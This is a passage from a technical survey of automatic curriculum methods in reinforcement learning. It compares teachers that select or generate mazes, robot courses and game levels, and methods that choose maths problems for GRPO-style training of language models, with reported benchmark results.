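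They also tested the two additions separately on the mazes, with five training runs each. The success rates were 49 percent with neither addition, 65 percent with prediction errors alone, 40 percent with co-learnability alone and 70 percent with both. Most of the improvement therefore came from the prediction errors. In a version of the robot navigation test with several robots, TRACED performed about as well as Sampling for Learnability but didn't need separate attempts to measure pass rates.

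### Noisy, stale and expensive scores

A teacher often has to estimate a pass rate from a handful of attempts. With ten attempts per measurement, the difference between two measurements of the coin toss's pass rate has a standard deviation of about 0.22, even though the true rate never changes. That is larger than C's real progress of 0.2. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 would take 200 attempts per measurement. Learnability is also unreliable when successes are rare. An agent with a 5 percent pass rate fails all ten attempts about 60 percent of the time, which makes the task look impossible.

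Taking the absolute value of single differences can make noise look like progress. Two attempts at the coin toss have different outcomes half the time, so its average absolute progress is 0.5. The average for C is only 0.34 when one attempt comes before the improvement and one after. The teacher would therefore rank the coin toss above C, which measuring learning progress was supposed to prevent. ALP-GMM is prone to this error because it compares single attempts. Matiisen and colleagues' teacher is less prone to it because it averages the differences before taking the absolute value, so rises and falls partly cancel.

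The agent changes while the program collects more attempts, so stored scores go out of date. If the program last measured a pass rate of 0.3 on task C, it stores a learnability of 0.21. Once the agent solves C 95 percent of the time, the true learnability is below 0.05, but the stored score stays at 0.21 until the program measures C again. Prioritized Level Replay limits this problem by returning to levels it has not played recently, and the attempts that update the scores also train the agent.

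Sampling for Learnability repeats all its measurements with the current policy. In the robot experiment, each round of measurement ran 5,000 levels for 2,000 steps each, a total of 10 million steps, while the 50 training updates that followed used about 6.6 million. Measurement added only about 10 percent to the running time (46 minutes instead of 42 with random levels), because the simulator ran thousands of levels in parallel and measurement involved no training. On a real robot or in a slow simulator, the same procedure could more than double the time. With several robots, a run took about 25 hours, compared with 18 for ACCEL. That comparison favoured Rutherford and colleagues' method because they matched the number of training updates instead of the computing time.

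A low pass rate can also mean that the agent is pursuing something else. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) describes this problem in Craftax, a survival game where the agent earns rewards for collecting resources and eating. When a practice level has its own goal, such as defeating a certain enemy, the agent may ignore that goal and collect the easier rewards, which makes the level look too hard. The paper's remedy is a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the agent's expected return in the ordinary game.

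### Predicting the effects of practice

Apart from co-learnability, all these scores treat each task separately. Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, divide the value of practising a task into progress on the task itself, the immediate change on other tasks, and the effect on what the agent can learn later. Learning progress estimates only the first part. Even a perfect estimate of that part is guaranteed to identify the best task to practise only if all tasks matter equally and practising one affects neither the others nor future learning.

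To estimate the rest, the method gives a language model descriptions of the tasks and the agent before training starts. For each pair of tasks, the model rates from 0 to 1 how much learning one would help with the other. Suppose it gives 0.9 for the step from collecting 8 pieces of wood to collecting 32, and 0.8 for the step from 32 to 64. If 64 is the target, the method multiplies these ratings together, then multiplies by a discount factor for each step. With a factor of 0.9, collecting 8 pieces has a *downstream potential* of 0.9² × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.58. The teacher multiplies this potential by the agent's measured progress on the 8-piece task, so it stops favouring that task once progress levels off.

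The language model also names tasks whose mastery would suggest that the agent is ready for a harder task, E. Once the agent has mastered these tasks, the teacher can assign E even if the agent has never succeeded at it.

Pappalardo and colleagues tested the method in Craftax with 256 goals. In one set of experiments, only one goal counted as the target and the others were available for practice. These are the average success rates on three targets after about 1.5 billion steps, over five training runs:

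| Target | Learning progress only | With language model predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Collect 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the method learned faster but finished at about the same level. Practising only the target gave a final success rate of zero in all four cases. The comparison with learning progress is somewhat one-sided, because that teacher gave weight only to the target and so had no basis for ranking practice goals until progress on the target appeared. Most of the gain came from downstream potential, while the readiness estimates mainly made learning start earlier.

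When all 256 goals counted equally, the predictions gave an early advantage that disappeared by the end of training. The advantage lasted only for an agent that could use its behaviour for one goal while pursuing another, which reached a final average success rate of 31.3 percent, compared with 25.5 percent for learning progress alone. The language model made its predictions once, before training, and the method included only helpful effects, so it could not account for practice on one task damaging another.

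## Generating new tasks as the agent improves

A score can only rank tasks that already exist. A program that places walls at random almost never produces a long, winding maze, so a teacher that selects from its output will rarely find one. The teacher can instead build the levels itself. *Unsupervised environment design* covers both approaches. A person supplies an environment with adjustable parts, such as the positions of walls, and a teacher creates or selects levels in response to the agent's current weaknesses.

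### Why a teacher should not aim for difficulty

The simplest way to train a level-building teacher is to reward it when the agent does badly. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) tried this in a grid where the teacher placed the agent, the goal and the walls. The teacher built levels with goals that the agent could not reach.

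Suppose the agent averages a return of 0.95 in an empty room, 0.1 in a hard maze and 0 in a room with a walled-off goal. A teacher that minimizes the agent's return picks the room with the walled-off goal, where the agent learns nothing. If the best possible returns are 0.95, 0.9 and 0, the regrets (best possible return minus the agent's return) are 0, 0.8 and 0, so a teacher that maximizes regret picks the hard maze.

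### PAIRED

The best possible return is usually unknown, so Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent. Their method, PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), trains a level designer, the agent itself and a rival agent together:

1. The designer places the agent, then the goal, then the walls one block at a time.
2. The agent and the rival each attempt the finished level several times.
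3. The program estimates regret as the rival's best return minus the agent's average return.
4. The designer and the rival train to increase this number, and the agent trains to reduce it.

If the rival's attempts earn 0, 0.6, 0 and 0.7 and the agent's earn 0, 0, 0.2 and 0, the estimate is 0.7 − 0.05 = 0.65. An impossible level gives zero, because the rival fails too.

When faster solutions earn more, the designer's best choice is the easiest level that the agent fails and the rival solves. Suppose the agent fails both a short maze and a long one, while the rival earns 0.9 in the short maze and 0.6 in the long one. The short maze then has the higher regret. Once the agent masters the short maze, regret there falls to about zero and the long maze becomes the better choice, so difficulty rises in steps.

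Dennis and colleagues tested five trained agents per method, ten times each, on human-designed mazes that no agent had trained on. PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at one maze and 18 percent at another. Agents trained against the low-return teacher succeeded in 10 percent and 0 percent, and agents trained on random levels solved neither maze. In another experiment, the teacher pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the low-return teacher could push at full strength, it held the robot's return at zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's teacher kept the task possible.

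### What the minimax-regret game guarantees

PAIRED approximates a game in which the teacher picks the level with the highest regret and the agent picks the policy that makes this highest regret as small as possible:

minimise over π the maximum over θ of [U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ)]

U(π, θ) is the expected return of policy π on level θ, and π*_θ is the best policy for that level. At an equilibrium, neither side can improve its result by changing only its own choice, and the agent's policy has the lowest possible worst-case regret.

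Dennis and colleagues also prove that such a policy solves every solvable level if three conditions hold. Every success must earn more than every failure, returns among successes and among failures must vary by less than the gap between the two groups, and at least one policy must be able to solve all the solvable levels. Suppose success earns between 0.8 and 1 and failure earns 0. A policy that succeeds wherever success is possible has a regret of at most 0.2, while a policy that fails on even one solvable level has a regret of at least 0.8 there. Minimising the worst regret therefore rules out the second policy. Maximising the worst return would not rule it out, because a single impossible level gives both policies a worst return of 0.

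PAIRED splits the teacher's side between the designer and the rival, so its proof must also assume that the two could not do better against the agent by changing their strategies together. Without this assumption, the proof guarantees only that the agent does at least as well as the rival on every level, which means little if the rival is weak. Training may also never reach an equilibrium.

### When regret cannot fall

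An agent may be unable to do its best on every level at once. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, use a T-shaped maze with the goal out of sight at the left or right end. The right choice earns 1 and the wrong one −1. The best policy for each single level turns the correct way and earns 1, but an agent that cannot tell the levels apart can only guess, and averages 0. Its regret stays at 1 however long it trains. (The coin toss in the earlier example had no regret because even a policy made for that one task could not win more often.)

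Suppose the teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, which give the agent a reward of 0.9 when solved. Regret on these mazes never exceeds 0.9, so the teacher chooses T-mazes indefinitely. The agent can reach the lowest possible worst-case regret, 1, without learning to solve any ordinary maze.

Beukman and colleagues repair this by playing the game in rounds:

1. The teacher and agent play until they settle on a set of high-regret levels.
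2. The agent's behaviour is then fixed in every situation that can arise on those levels.
3. They play again with the remaining levels, and the agent changes its behaviour only in situations it could not have met before.
4. The rounds continue until no levels remain.

The worst regret over all levels stays at its minimum, and each new round cannot increase the worst regret on the remaining levels. The practical version, ReMiDi, runs a few rounds and discards new levels that look identical to earlier ones throughout an attempt.

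In one test, the agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64, and the teacher could show or hide the answer. The reward was 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other when the answer was visible, and 10 or −10 when it was hidden. A random guess with the answer hidden averages about −9.7, against a best possible 10, so its regret is about 19.7. With the answer visible, regret cannot exceed 2. A teacher given the exact regret almost never showed the answer, and its agent failed when the answer was visible in testing. ReMiDi's agent chose correctly every time the answer was visible, and guessed just as well as the other agent when it was hidden.

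Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to produce the fault and acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. In those benchmarks, one policy could often do well on every level, and the methods used only rough estimates of regret. ReMiDi also requires knowing which sequences of observations each level can produce, which may be impractical in a larger environment.

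### Editing levels that were useful before

PAIRED's designer is hard to train because it gets one reward for a whole level, with no indication of which blocks mattered. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which replaces the trained designer with random edits. After the agent practises a stored level, ACCEL makes a few changes to it, such as adding a wall or moving the goal. The agent then attempts the edited level without training on it, and ACCEL stores the level only if its positive value loss, the stand-in for regret, is high.

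The method assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only a little. If so, editing one useful level can produce many others. Three edits of the same maze can look alike from the starting position but require the agent to go up, go left or find a way round a blocked path, so it has to explore instead of memorising a route.

Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL produced mazes with more walls and longer solutions than the other methods did. Parker-Holder and colleagues tested its agents on mazes of 51 by 51 squares, where an attempt could last over 5,000 steps, ten times longer than in training. The agents succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for those trained with Prioritized Level Replay, and the successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall. On obstacle courses for a two-legged walker, ACCEL reached nearly 75 percent of the best possible score, almost three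 times the result of Prioritized Level Replay. Starting with simple levels contributed more to the gain on the obstacle courses than in the mazes.

These results depend on how well the score identifies useful levels. In the robot navigation test described earlier, ACCEL mostly stored levels the agent had already mastered, and editing those may just produce more easy levels.

### Evolving pairs of environments and agents

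An earlier method, POET, also edits environments but trains a separate agent for each one. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, applied it to the two-legged walker:

1. The program starts with one flat course and one untrained walker.
2. Each walker trains on its own course.
3. At intervals, the program makes altered copies of courses on which the walker scores at least 200. It keeps a new course only if its walker scores between 50 and 300 there, which excludes courses that are far too hard or too easy.
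4. The program regularly tries each walker on the other courses. If a visiting walker does better than the resident one, it takes over.

The last step can help in unexpected ways. On flat ground, one walker learned to shuffle along in a crouch. A copy trained on a course with small stumps learned to stand up and jump. The program then moved this copy back to the flat course, where it replaced the crouching walker and eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of training. Without transfers, POET never solved a course from the hardest category.

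Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers directly on three courses that POET had solved. The best of five attempts on each course scored between 13.6 and 39.6, far below the 230 needed for success. The walkers had learned to stop in front of obstacles, because falling carried a 100-point penalty. A curriculum that moved straight from flat ground towards each target course, with the same training budget as POET, often worked for the easiest category of course but not for the two harder ones. Because the targets were chosen from courses that POET had already solved, the comparison doesn't show that POET would reach a target chosen in advance, and the researchers say that POET cannot guarantee this.

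POET also needs a lot of computation. Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores and produced a collection of specialists. ACCEL trains one generalist on a single graphics processor. On random courses from POET's hardest category, ACCEL's walkers succeeded 12 percent of the time, against 1 to 2 percent for the other single-agent methods. They did poorly on six specific courses that POET's specialists had solved, so training one walker for everything sacrifices performance on some courses.

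### One agent sets goals for another

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (2017) introduced *asymmetric self-play*, in which an agent called Alice sets a task by doing it and another called Bob has to do the same. In *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (2021), Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues used this method to train a simulated robot arm. Alice moves objects on a table for a fixed number of steps, and the final arrangement becomes Bob's goal. Bob starts from the original arrangement in a separate copy of the simulator. Alice gets a reward of 5 if Bob fails and 0 if Bob succeeds, with a bonus of 1 for a valid goal and a penalty of 3 for leaving an object outside the working area.

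Alice earns reward when Bob fails, much like the teacher that walled off the goal. But in a deterministic simulator, Alice cannot set an impossible goal, because Alice has just reached it. Alice's actions also provide an example solution, which the program trains Bob to imitate when Bob fails. When Bob succeeds, the program ignores the example, since Alice may have taken a clumsy route.

Bob learned to stack blocks, set a table and solve simple puzzles without practising them as set tasks. Random placement would rarely have produced some of the necessary goals, such as an object held in the air. The method suits problems where a goal is an arrangement of things that an agent can reach and a simulator can reset. It is less suitable when chance affects the result. If Alice could roll a die and set a six as the goal, Bob could not reliably reproduce it.

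### Building a level while the agent explores

ACCEL still depends on random changes, which may rarely produce the important features. In a maze with a locked door and a key, most random layouts let the agent walk around the door, so it doesn't need the key. Layouts that require the key become rarer as the maze grows.

Dynamic Environment Generation (DEGen) returns to a trained designer but makes its task easier. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) have the designer build each part of the maze only when that part comes into the agent's view. The designer can then receive a reward for each part based on what the agent does next, and it never gets credit or blame for areas the agent didn't visit.

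They also replace positive value loss and similar estimates of regret with *Maximised Negative Advantage*, a score that looks for prospects the agent lost. For a window of n steps starting at time t, it is

G = max over k from 0 to n of R(t, k) − R(t, n)

R(t, k) is the discounted reward over the next k steps plus the value network's prediction for the state the agent reaches after them. Suppose there is no reward or discounting, and the network predicts 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.2. The score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, because the agent reached a promising position and then fell back to a worse one. The method averages these scores over windows of different lengths and over the whole attempt.

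A value network that overestimates returns could give an impossible level a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This also excludes levels that are possible but still too hard for the agent.

Mead and colleagues trained agents on key mazes of three sizes, with eight runs per method, and tested them on mazes that required the key. DEGen did best at 13 by 13 squares, and it led Prioritized Level Replay and ACCEL by a substantial margin at 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, even though those methods also used the new score. In ordinary mazes without keys, it only matched them. The agents were compared after equal numbers of updates, but DEGen took about four times as long to train, so the comparison doesn't show which method is best for a fixed amount of computation. DEGen also requires information about which parts of a level the agent can see,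 which is simple to get in a grid but harder in a three-dimensional game.

### Matching tasks to levels

So far the teacher has changed the world or the goal, but a general agent needs to follow many instructions in many worlds. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which trained in XLand 2.0, where each task combines a game, a three-dimensional world and sometimes other players. The agent could try a task several times and remember what it had learned, although the world reset between tries. Its training combined a curriculum with an attention-based memory and distillation, in which one network learns from another. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) lists the automated curriculum among the techniques that contributed to the agent's abilities.

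Combining tasks and worlds at random can produce impossible tasks, such as an instruction to open a red door in a world without doors. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) generates instructions and grid worlds together. Its method, ATLAS, applies Prioritized Level Replay or ACCEL to pairs of instructions and worlds. An edit can add a room, change a step of the instruction, or turn a partly completed attempt into a new task that starts where the agent stopped.

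When the program drew instructions and worlds independently, only 2.7 percent of the pairs were solvable. An agent trained on these random pairs solved almost nothing, while the agents with curricula did well. The researchers then restricted instructions to objects present in the world, which made 83.4 percent of the pairs solvable. With this restriction, random sampling reached a success rate of about 91.6 percent on hand-designed problems and matched the curricula, which had improved by only 1 to 3 percent. Most of the curricula's earlier advantage therefore came from avoiding impossible pairs.

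The size of the edits also mattered. ACCEL normally made seven to ten changes at a time. Performance dropped by about 15 percent when it made three and about 40 percent when it made only one. With enough changes per edit, ACCEL performed about as well starting from a single room, one object and a one-step instruction as it did starting from varied random problems.

### Levels written as code

A teacher that only adjusts settings can build only the tasks those settings allow. In Dreaming in Code, discussed earlier, a language model writes each level of the survival game Craftax as a Python program. It can change the map, the starting equipment, the rules of combat and the goal. The system looks for a level that the agent solves at least half the time and whose existing variants are all still too hard. The language model receives this level's description and the agent's success rates, then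 writes a new variant. One early level gave the agent ready-made workstations and nearby resources for making iron armour. After the agent improved, the model removed this help and extended the goal.

Mitsides and colleagues trained every method for 2 billion steps, including the steps spent in generated levels. The strongest alternative was the same agent without a curriculum. The replay methods could only choose among random maps and had no way to change the game's rules. On 1,024 new worlds, the results were as follows:

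| Version | Average return |
|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6 |
| Random choice of the level to build on | 46.4 |
| Smaller language model (30 billion parameters instead of 235 billion) | 44.4 |
| Language model sets only the goal | 42.8 |
| No information about the agent or earlier levels | 41.1 |
| No curriculum | 41.6 |

Writing new levels did not help unless the language model was given information about what the agent could do, and setting goals without changing the world helped very little. Agents trained with the full method also defeated one late-game enemy in 15 percent of attempts and another in 11 percent, while agents trained with the other curriculum methods or no curriculum never defeated either. When the level to build on was chosen at random, average return fell only slightly, but success against these enemies fell below 1 percent. The methods were compared over the same number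 of game steps, which does not account for the compute used to run the language model.

A language model can also set tasks and judge the results. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google's Gemini model proposes instructions that fit the current state of a three-dimensional virtual world, then scores the agent's attempts. Training on these scored attempts improved the agent, and the paper describes this as an initial step towards self-improvement. Nobody has to write a reward for each task by hand, but the agent would learn the wrong behaviour from any attempt that Gemini wrongly scored as a success.

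### Choosing a generator and recognising a failing one

Where random levels are mostly solvable and varied, selecting among them is the sensible starting point, and the results from ATLAS suggest fixing the random generator before adding a teacher. The other generators make sense under narrower conditions:

| Generator | Suitable setting | Likely sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | Useful structures are rare and a rival can learn to solve them | Estimated regret is near zero, but both agents fail the target |
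| ACCEL | Small edits change difficulty gradually | Few edited levels score well, or the agent already solves most stored levels |
| POET | Many specialists are useful and computing power is plentiful | New courses stop passing the score limits |
| Asymmetric self-play | Goals are states that an agent can reach in a resettable simulator | Bob solves every goal, or never reproduces Alice's |
| DEGen | Important features are rare in large, partly visible levels | Levels look alike, or no new feature affects the agent's route |
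| Code from a language model | The rules or starting conditions need to change | Programs crash, or the agent ignores their goals |

A sign of irreducible regret is that the teacher keeps choosing one kind of level and the agent's regret there stays high and flat. The success rate on training levels is a poor guide to any of these failures, because the teacher changes the levels as the agent changes. In Dreaming in Code, the success rate stayed near 50 percent while the levels became harder. A teacher that kept choosing levels decided by a coin toss would also produce a 50 percent success rate, so only a fixed set of test levels can distinguish the two cases.

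## Choosing problems when training language models

Language models are usually trained on a fixed collection of problems, so the teacher chooses among existing problems instead of building new ones. The scores used for mazes still apply, but each attempt takes more compute because a single answer to a maths problem can be thousands of words long. The number of extra answers a selection method needs therefore matters as much as the accuracy it reaches.

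### When a group of answers teaches something

Under GRPO, only a mixed group, with both right and wrong answers, produces an update. If the model solves a problem with probability p and writes G independent answers, the chance of a mixed group is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | over 99% |
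| 0.5 | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem the model solves 90 percent of the time is as likely to produce a mixed group as one it solves 10 percent of the time.

Mixed groups also differ in how large an update they produce. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that when k of G answers are correct, the update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's scores, √(k(G − k))/G. For eight answers this is 0.5 when four are correct and 0.33 when one is, so a single success still gives about two thirds of the largest update. Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, so their update is proportional to its square, which is the learnability p(1 − p) measured on the group. A single success then gives only 44 percent of the largest update.

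Uniform groups are common. Bay and Yearick calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight would be uniform on Big-Math, a collection of about 216,000 problems with recorded pass rates. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B answer each of 37,970 maths problems eight times before training. The model got all eight answers right or all eight wrong on 51.4 percent of the problems.

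### Filtering once before training

The simplest remedy is to measure pass rates before training and remove the problems the model would learn nothing from. POLARIS, a training recipe that Koyluoglu describes, removes problems the model solves in all eight attempts. At the end of each training stage, it also removes problems with a pass rate above 0.9.

Filtering adds no computation to training, but measuring the problems' difficulty beforehand can take a lot. Eight answers to each of 37,970 problems make about 304,000, while Koyluoglu's longest training runs used only 32,000. The measurement makes sense if training is much longer or if many runs start from the same model, as they did in this study. *ThinkPrior* (2026) likewise reuses its initial difficulty estimates across several runs.

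In Koyluoglu's experiments, choosing problems once before training achieved half to two thirds of an adaptive method's improvement over uniform sampling. This is a good result for such a simple step, although a fixed filter cannot adapt as the model improves.

### Discarding uniform groups

*DAPO* (2025) introduced *dynamic sampling*, which adapts the choice of problems to the model by checking each group of answers after the model writes it. The program discards groups that are all right or all wrong and draws new problems until the batch is full. If half of all groups are uniform, filling a batch of 100 takes about 200 groups. Without this step, each batch contains fewer useful groups as the model masters more problems, and the updates become noisier.

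The researchers added five changes to GRPO one at a time while training a 32-billion-parameter model. Dynamic sampling, the last change, raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 42 to 50 percent. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain equals about two and a half problems, though each score averages 32 attempts at the whole exam. With dynamic sampling, training needed more answers but fewer steps, and total time changed little. The extra answers added less time than their number suggests because the system generated answers in parallel and mostly waited for the longest ones.

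Training can still require generating many answers. Koyluoglu found that DAPO needed 2.1 times as many answers as the adaptive method to reach the same accuracy. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to write database queries, draws 12 candidate problems for every place in the batch and generates 16 answers to each, or 192 answers per place. Discarding the uniform groups saves only the later training computation.

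Some comparisons found no benefit. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2 percent over four tests with plain GRPO and 70.6 percent when the program replaced uniform groups. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also reports that dynamic sampling used more resources without raising accuracy. Its explanation is that the method can remove the correct answers to a problem and leave the worse ones. DAPO's rule removes only whole groups, so that study may have tested a different procedure.

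Dynamic sampling also changes the mixture of problems. With eight answers per problem, it discards a problem with a pass rate of 0.01 about 92 percent of the time. The discarded answers would have taught the model nothing, but the replacement problems are mostly of medium difficulty, so medium problems make up more of each batch. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this could limit progress on the hardest problems the model can learn from, and instead generates more answers when the first few are all correct or all wrong. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but gives more weight to the rare correct answers on hard problems.

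### Sampling by learnability

Dynamic sampling accepts any mixed group, whether the model got one answer right or four. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, rank the candidates by learnability, as Rutherford and colleagues did with mazes:

1. The program draws four times as many problems as the batch needs.
2. The model answers each one eight times.
3. The program keeps the quarter of the problems with the highest p(1 − p).
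4. The model trains on those, and the program starts again with new candidates.

Foster and colleagues support this with a bound. The expected improvement from a small update is roughly proportional to the squared length of the gradient, the direction in which training moves the network's weights. They show that this squared length is at most learnability multiplied by another factor, assuming, among other things, that certain terms in the gradient are uncorrelated. Training on a problem with low learnability therefore yields little improvement, but the same can happen when learnability is high, as with the coin toss among the five example tasks.

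They tested the method with GRPO and with two versions of PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older method that estimates the value of each step in an answer. The standard version predicts these values with a second network, and VinePPO measures them by making extra attempts from partway through an answer. The last column shows how many times fewer training steps the method needed to match uniform sampling's best accuracy.

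| Training method and problems | Uniform sampling | Learnability | Fewer steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, MATH | 19.1% | 21.8% | 2.5 times |
| PPO, GSM8K | 51.1% | 53.2% | 1.9 times |
| VinePPO, MATH | 22.8% | 24.9% | 3.2 times |
| VinePPO, GSM8K | 53.2% | 55.9% | 3.3 times |
| GRPO, ORZ57K | 35.5% | 37.1% | 1.5 times |

The method needs fewer training steps than uniform sampling, but it can need more generated answers. With GRPO, each step used about four times as many answers, so the method needed about 2.7 times as many in total to match uniform sampling. It can still save time, because generating an answer is much faster than training on it. With PPO, a step took 280 seconds instead of 220, but the method needed 2.5 times fewer steps on MATH, which roughly halved the training time. VinePPO already generates so many answers that the selection added only 50 seconds to a 2,000-second step.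 Training on all the extra answers instead of the best quarter was sometimes nearly as accurate but much slower.

Foster and colleagues also describe a version that trains on every answer the model generates. The model first answers each candidate problem twice, and the program then assigns more pairs of attempts to each problem in proportion to its measured learnability. Its batches were nearly as learnable as the full method's and required a quarter as many answers.

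Learnable problems became harder to find during training. On GSM8K with VinePPO, accuracy on the training problems neared 95 percent, and the program had to draw eight times as many candidate problems as it needed. Accuracy on new problems stayed below 60 percent, so a lack of learnable training problems was not the main obstacle. The researchers also applied the method to a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning. They still found many learnable problems, but training on them hardly improved the model.

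### Remembering scores between steps

LILO discards its measurements after every step. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (Fatemi, 2026) instead keeps a running pass rate, p, for each problem and always trains the model on the problems with the highest p(1 − p). The answers used for training also update the pass rates. Problems the model always solves go into one pool, and problems it never solves go into another. Every ten steps, the program retests one problem from the solved pool, in case the model has forgotten it, and three from the unsolved pool. If each retest takes eight answers, as a training attempt does, retesting adds about 10 percent to the total number of answers.

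Fatemi trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems for 250 steps, with four problems per step. The model did better than one trained with uniform sampling almost every time they were tested on two maths benchmarks. But this was a single small run, and progress appeared to level off when training continued.

More than 600 of the 1,000 problems were never selected. Every problem started with a score of 0.2, but a problem with three, four or five correct answers out of eight scores at least 0.23, so the program kept returning to those problems instead of trying new ones. One batch in eight was drawn at random, but over 60 percent of the collection was nearly or completely unsolvable for this model, so most random draws only added to the unsolved pool. With 300 problems in that pool and three retests every ten steps, each problem would also wait about 1,000 steps for a retest, four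 times the length of the run.

Keeping a separate score for each problem is even less useful when the collection is large. In Koyluoglu's runs, the model practised each problem at most 0.21 times on average, so most problems were never measured a second time. Koyluoglu's method pools the problems into nine bins, by how many of the eight initial answers were correct. For each bin, the program estimates how varied the scores within a group are, and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. For each place in the batch, it draws a random value from each bin's range of plausible estimates, then takes a problem from the bin with the highest draw. This rule, called Thompson sampling, usually picks the bin with the highest estimate but sometimes tries an uncertain one. A bin's estimate grows more uncertain while the bin goes unused, so the program eventually tries it again.

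The method needs no extra answers once training starts. The untrained model scored 37.5 percent on new maths problems, and training raised this to at most 41.6 percent with uniform sampling and 42.9 percent with the bins. The comparison is unusually careful because Koyluoglu tried ten ways of dividing answers among problems, tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and ran each setting twice. The bins scored higher in seven of the ten configurations, and their advantage grew with the number of answers per step.

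### A selector trained on improvement

All of these methods use pass rates to guess where the model will improve. *ACTOR-CURATOR* (Gu, Light and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict the improvement from a problem's text. At each step, this *curator* picks 256 of 2,048 candidate problems. The main model answers each chosen problem eight times and trains on the results. The curator then receives a reward for picking problems where this training made the good answers more likely.

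Suppose two of eight answers are correct. Relative to the group average of 0.25, a correct answer is worth +0.75 and a wrong one −0.25. If the update multiplies the probability of each correct answer by 1.2 and of each wrong one by 0.933, the estimated improvement is

(2 × 0.75 × 1.2 − 6 × 0.25 × 0.933)/8 = 0.05

This matches a rise in the pass rate from 0.25 to 0.30. Calculating it only requires running the updated model over existing answers, so the method generates no new ones. The curator and these calculations added 9 to 19 percent to the running time.

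The researchers compared the curator with two other adaptive methods. One chooses among groups of problems that people have sorted by hand, and the other trains a network to predict pass rates and picks problems near 50 percent. Each figure is the highest test accuracy, in percent, within 100 steps for a three-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Uniform sampling | Hand-sorted groups | Predicted pass rate | Curator |
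|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 44.7 | 58.9 | 57.2 | 62.1 |
| Zebra logic puzzles | 35.1 | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 |
| ARC-1D pattern puzzles | 26.7 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 36.4 |
| MATH500 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 30.0 |

Gu and colleagues also report that the curator reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with speedups of 24 to 81 percent, counted in training steps. The gains on Countdown and ARC-1D are large, but on AIME the curator's lead is two problems out of 30, and on MATH500 uniform sampling did best. Reporting the highest of several test scores also favours methods whose results fluctuate.

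Like most of the scores used for mazes, the curator's reward does not measure how practising one problem affects others. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is exact only when each problem has a separate part of the policy, which is not true of a language model.

*Goldilocks RL* (2026) describes another weakness of predicting pass rates. Suppose a predictor cannot tell apart two kinds of problem, one that the model always solves and one that it never solves. If they are equally common, the predictor gives them all a pass rate of 0.5, so they look ideal, yet none of them produces a mixed group. *Goldilocks RL* avoids this by training its selector to predict how much the scores within a group will vary.

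### A step harder than medium

Choosing problems near a 50 percent pass rate gives the largest updates, but large updates do not necessarily produce the best model. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K. The model answered each problem eight times, and a problem counted towards the update only if the number of correct answers fell within the current band:

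| Band | Correct answers out of 8 |
|---|---|
| 1, easier | 5–7 |
| 2, moderately easy | 4–6 |
| 3, medium | 3–5 |
| 4, moderately hard | 2–4 |
| 5, harder | 1–3 |

One curriculum stayed in the medium band throughout. A staged curriculum started in band 1 and moved up whenever progress stopped. To detect this, the researchers tested the model every 50 updates on 128 problems set aside for each band. If two tests in a row failed to beat the best result by more than 1.07 percentage points, the researchers' estimate of measurement noise, training moved to the next band, starting from the best version of the model. A third curriculum sorted all the problems from easy to hard before training and never changed the order.

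The model scored 0.6141 on the GSM8K test before training. These are the averages and standard deviations over three runs:

| Training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no selection | 0.6444 ± 0.0026 |
| Fixed medium band | 0.6449 ± 0.0024 |
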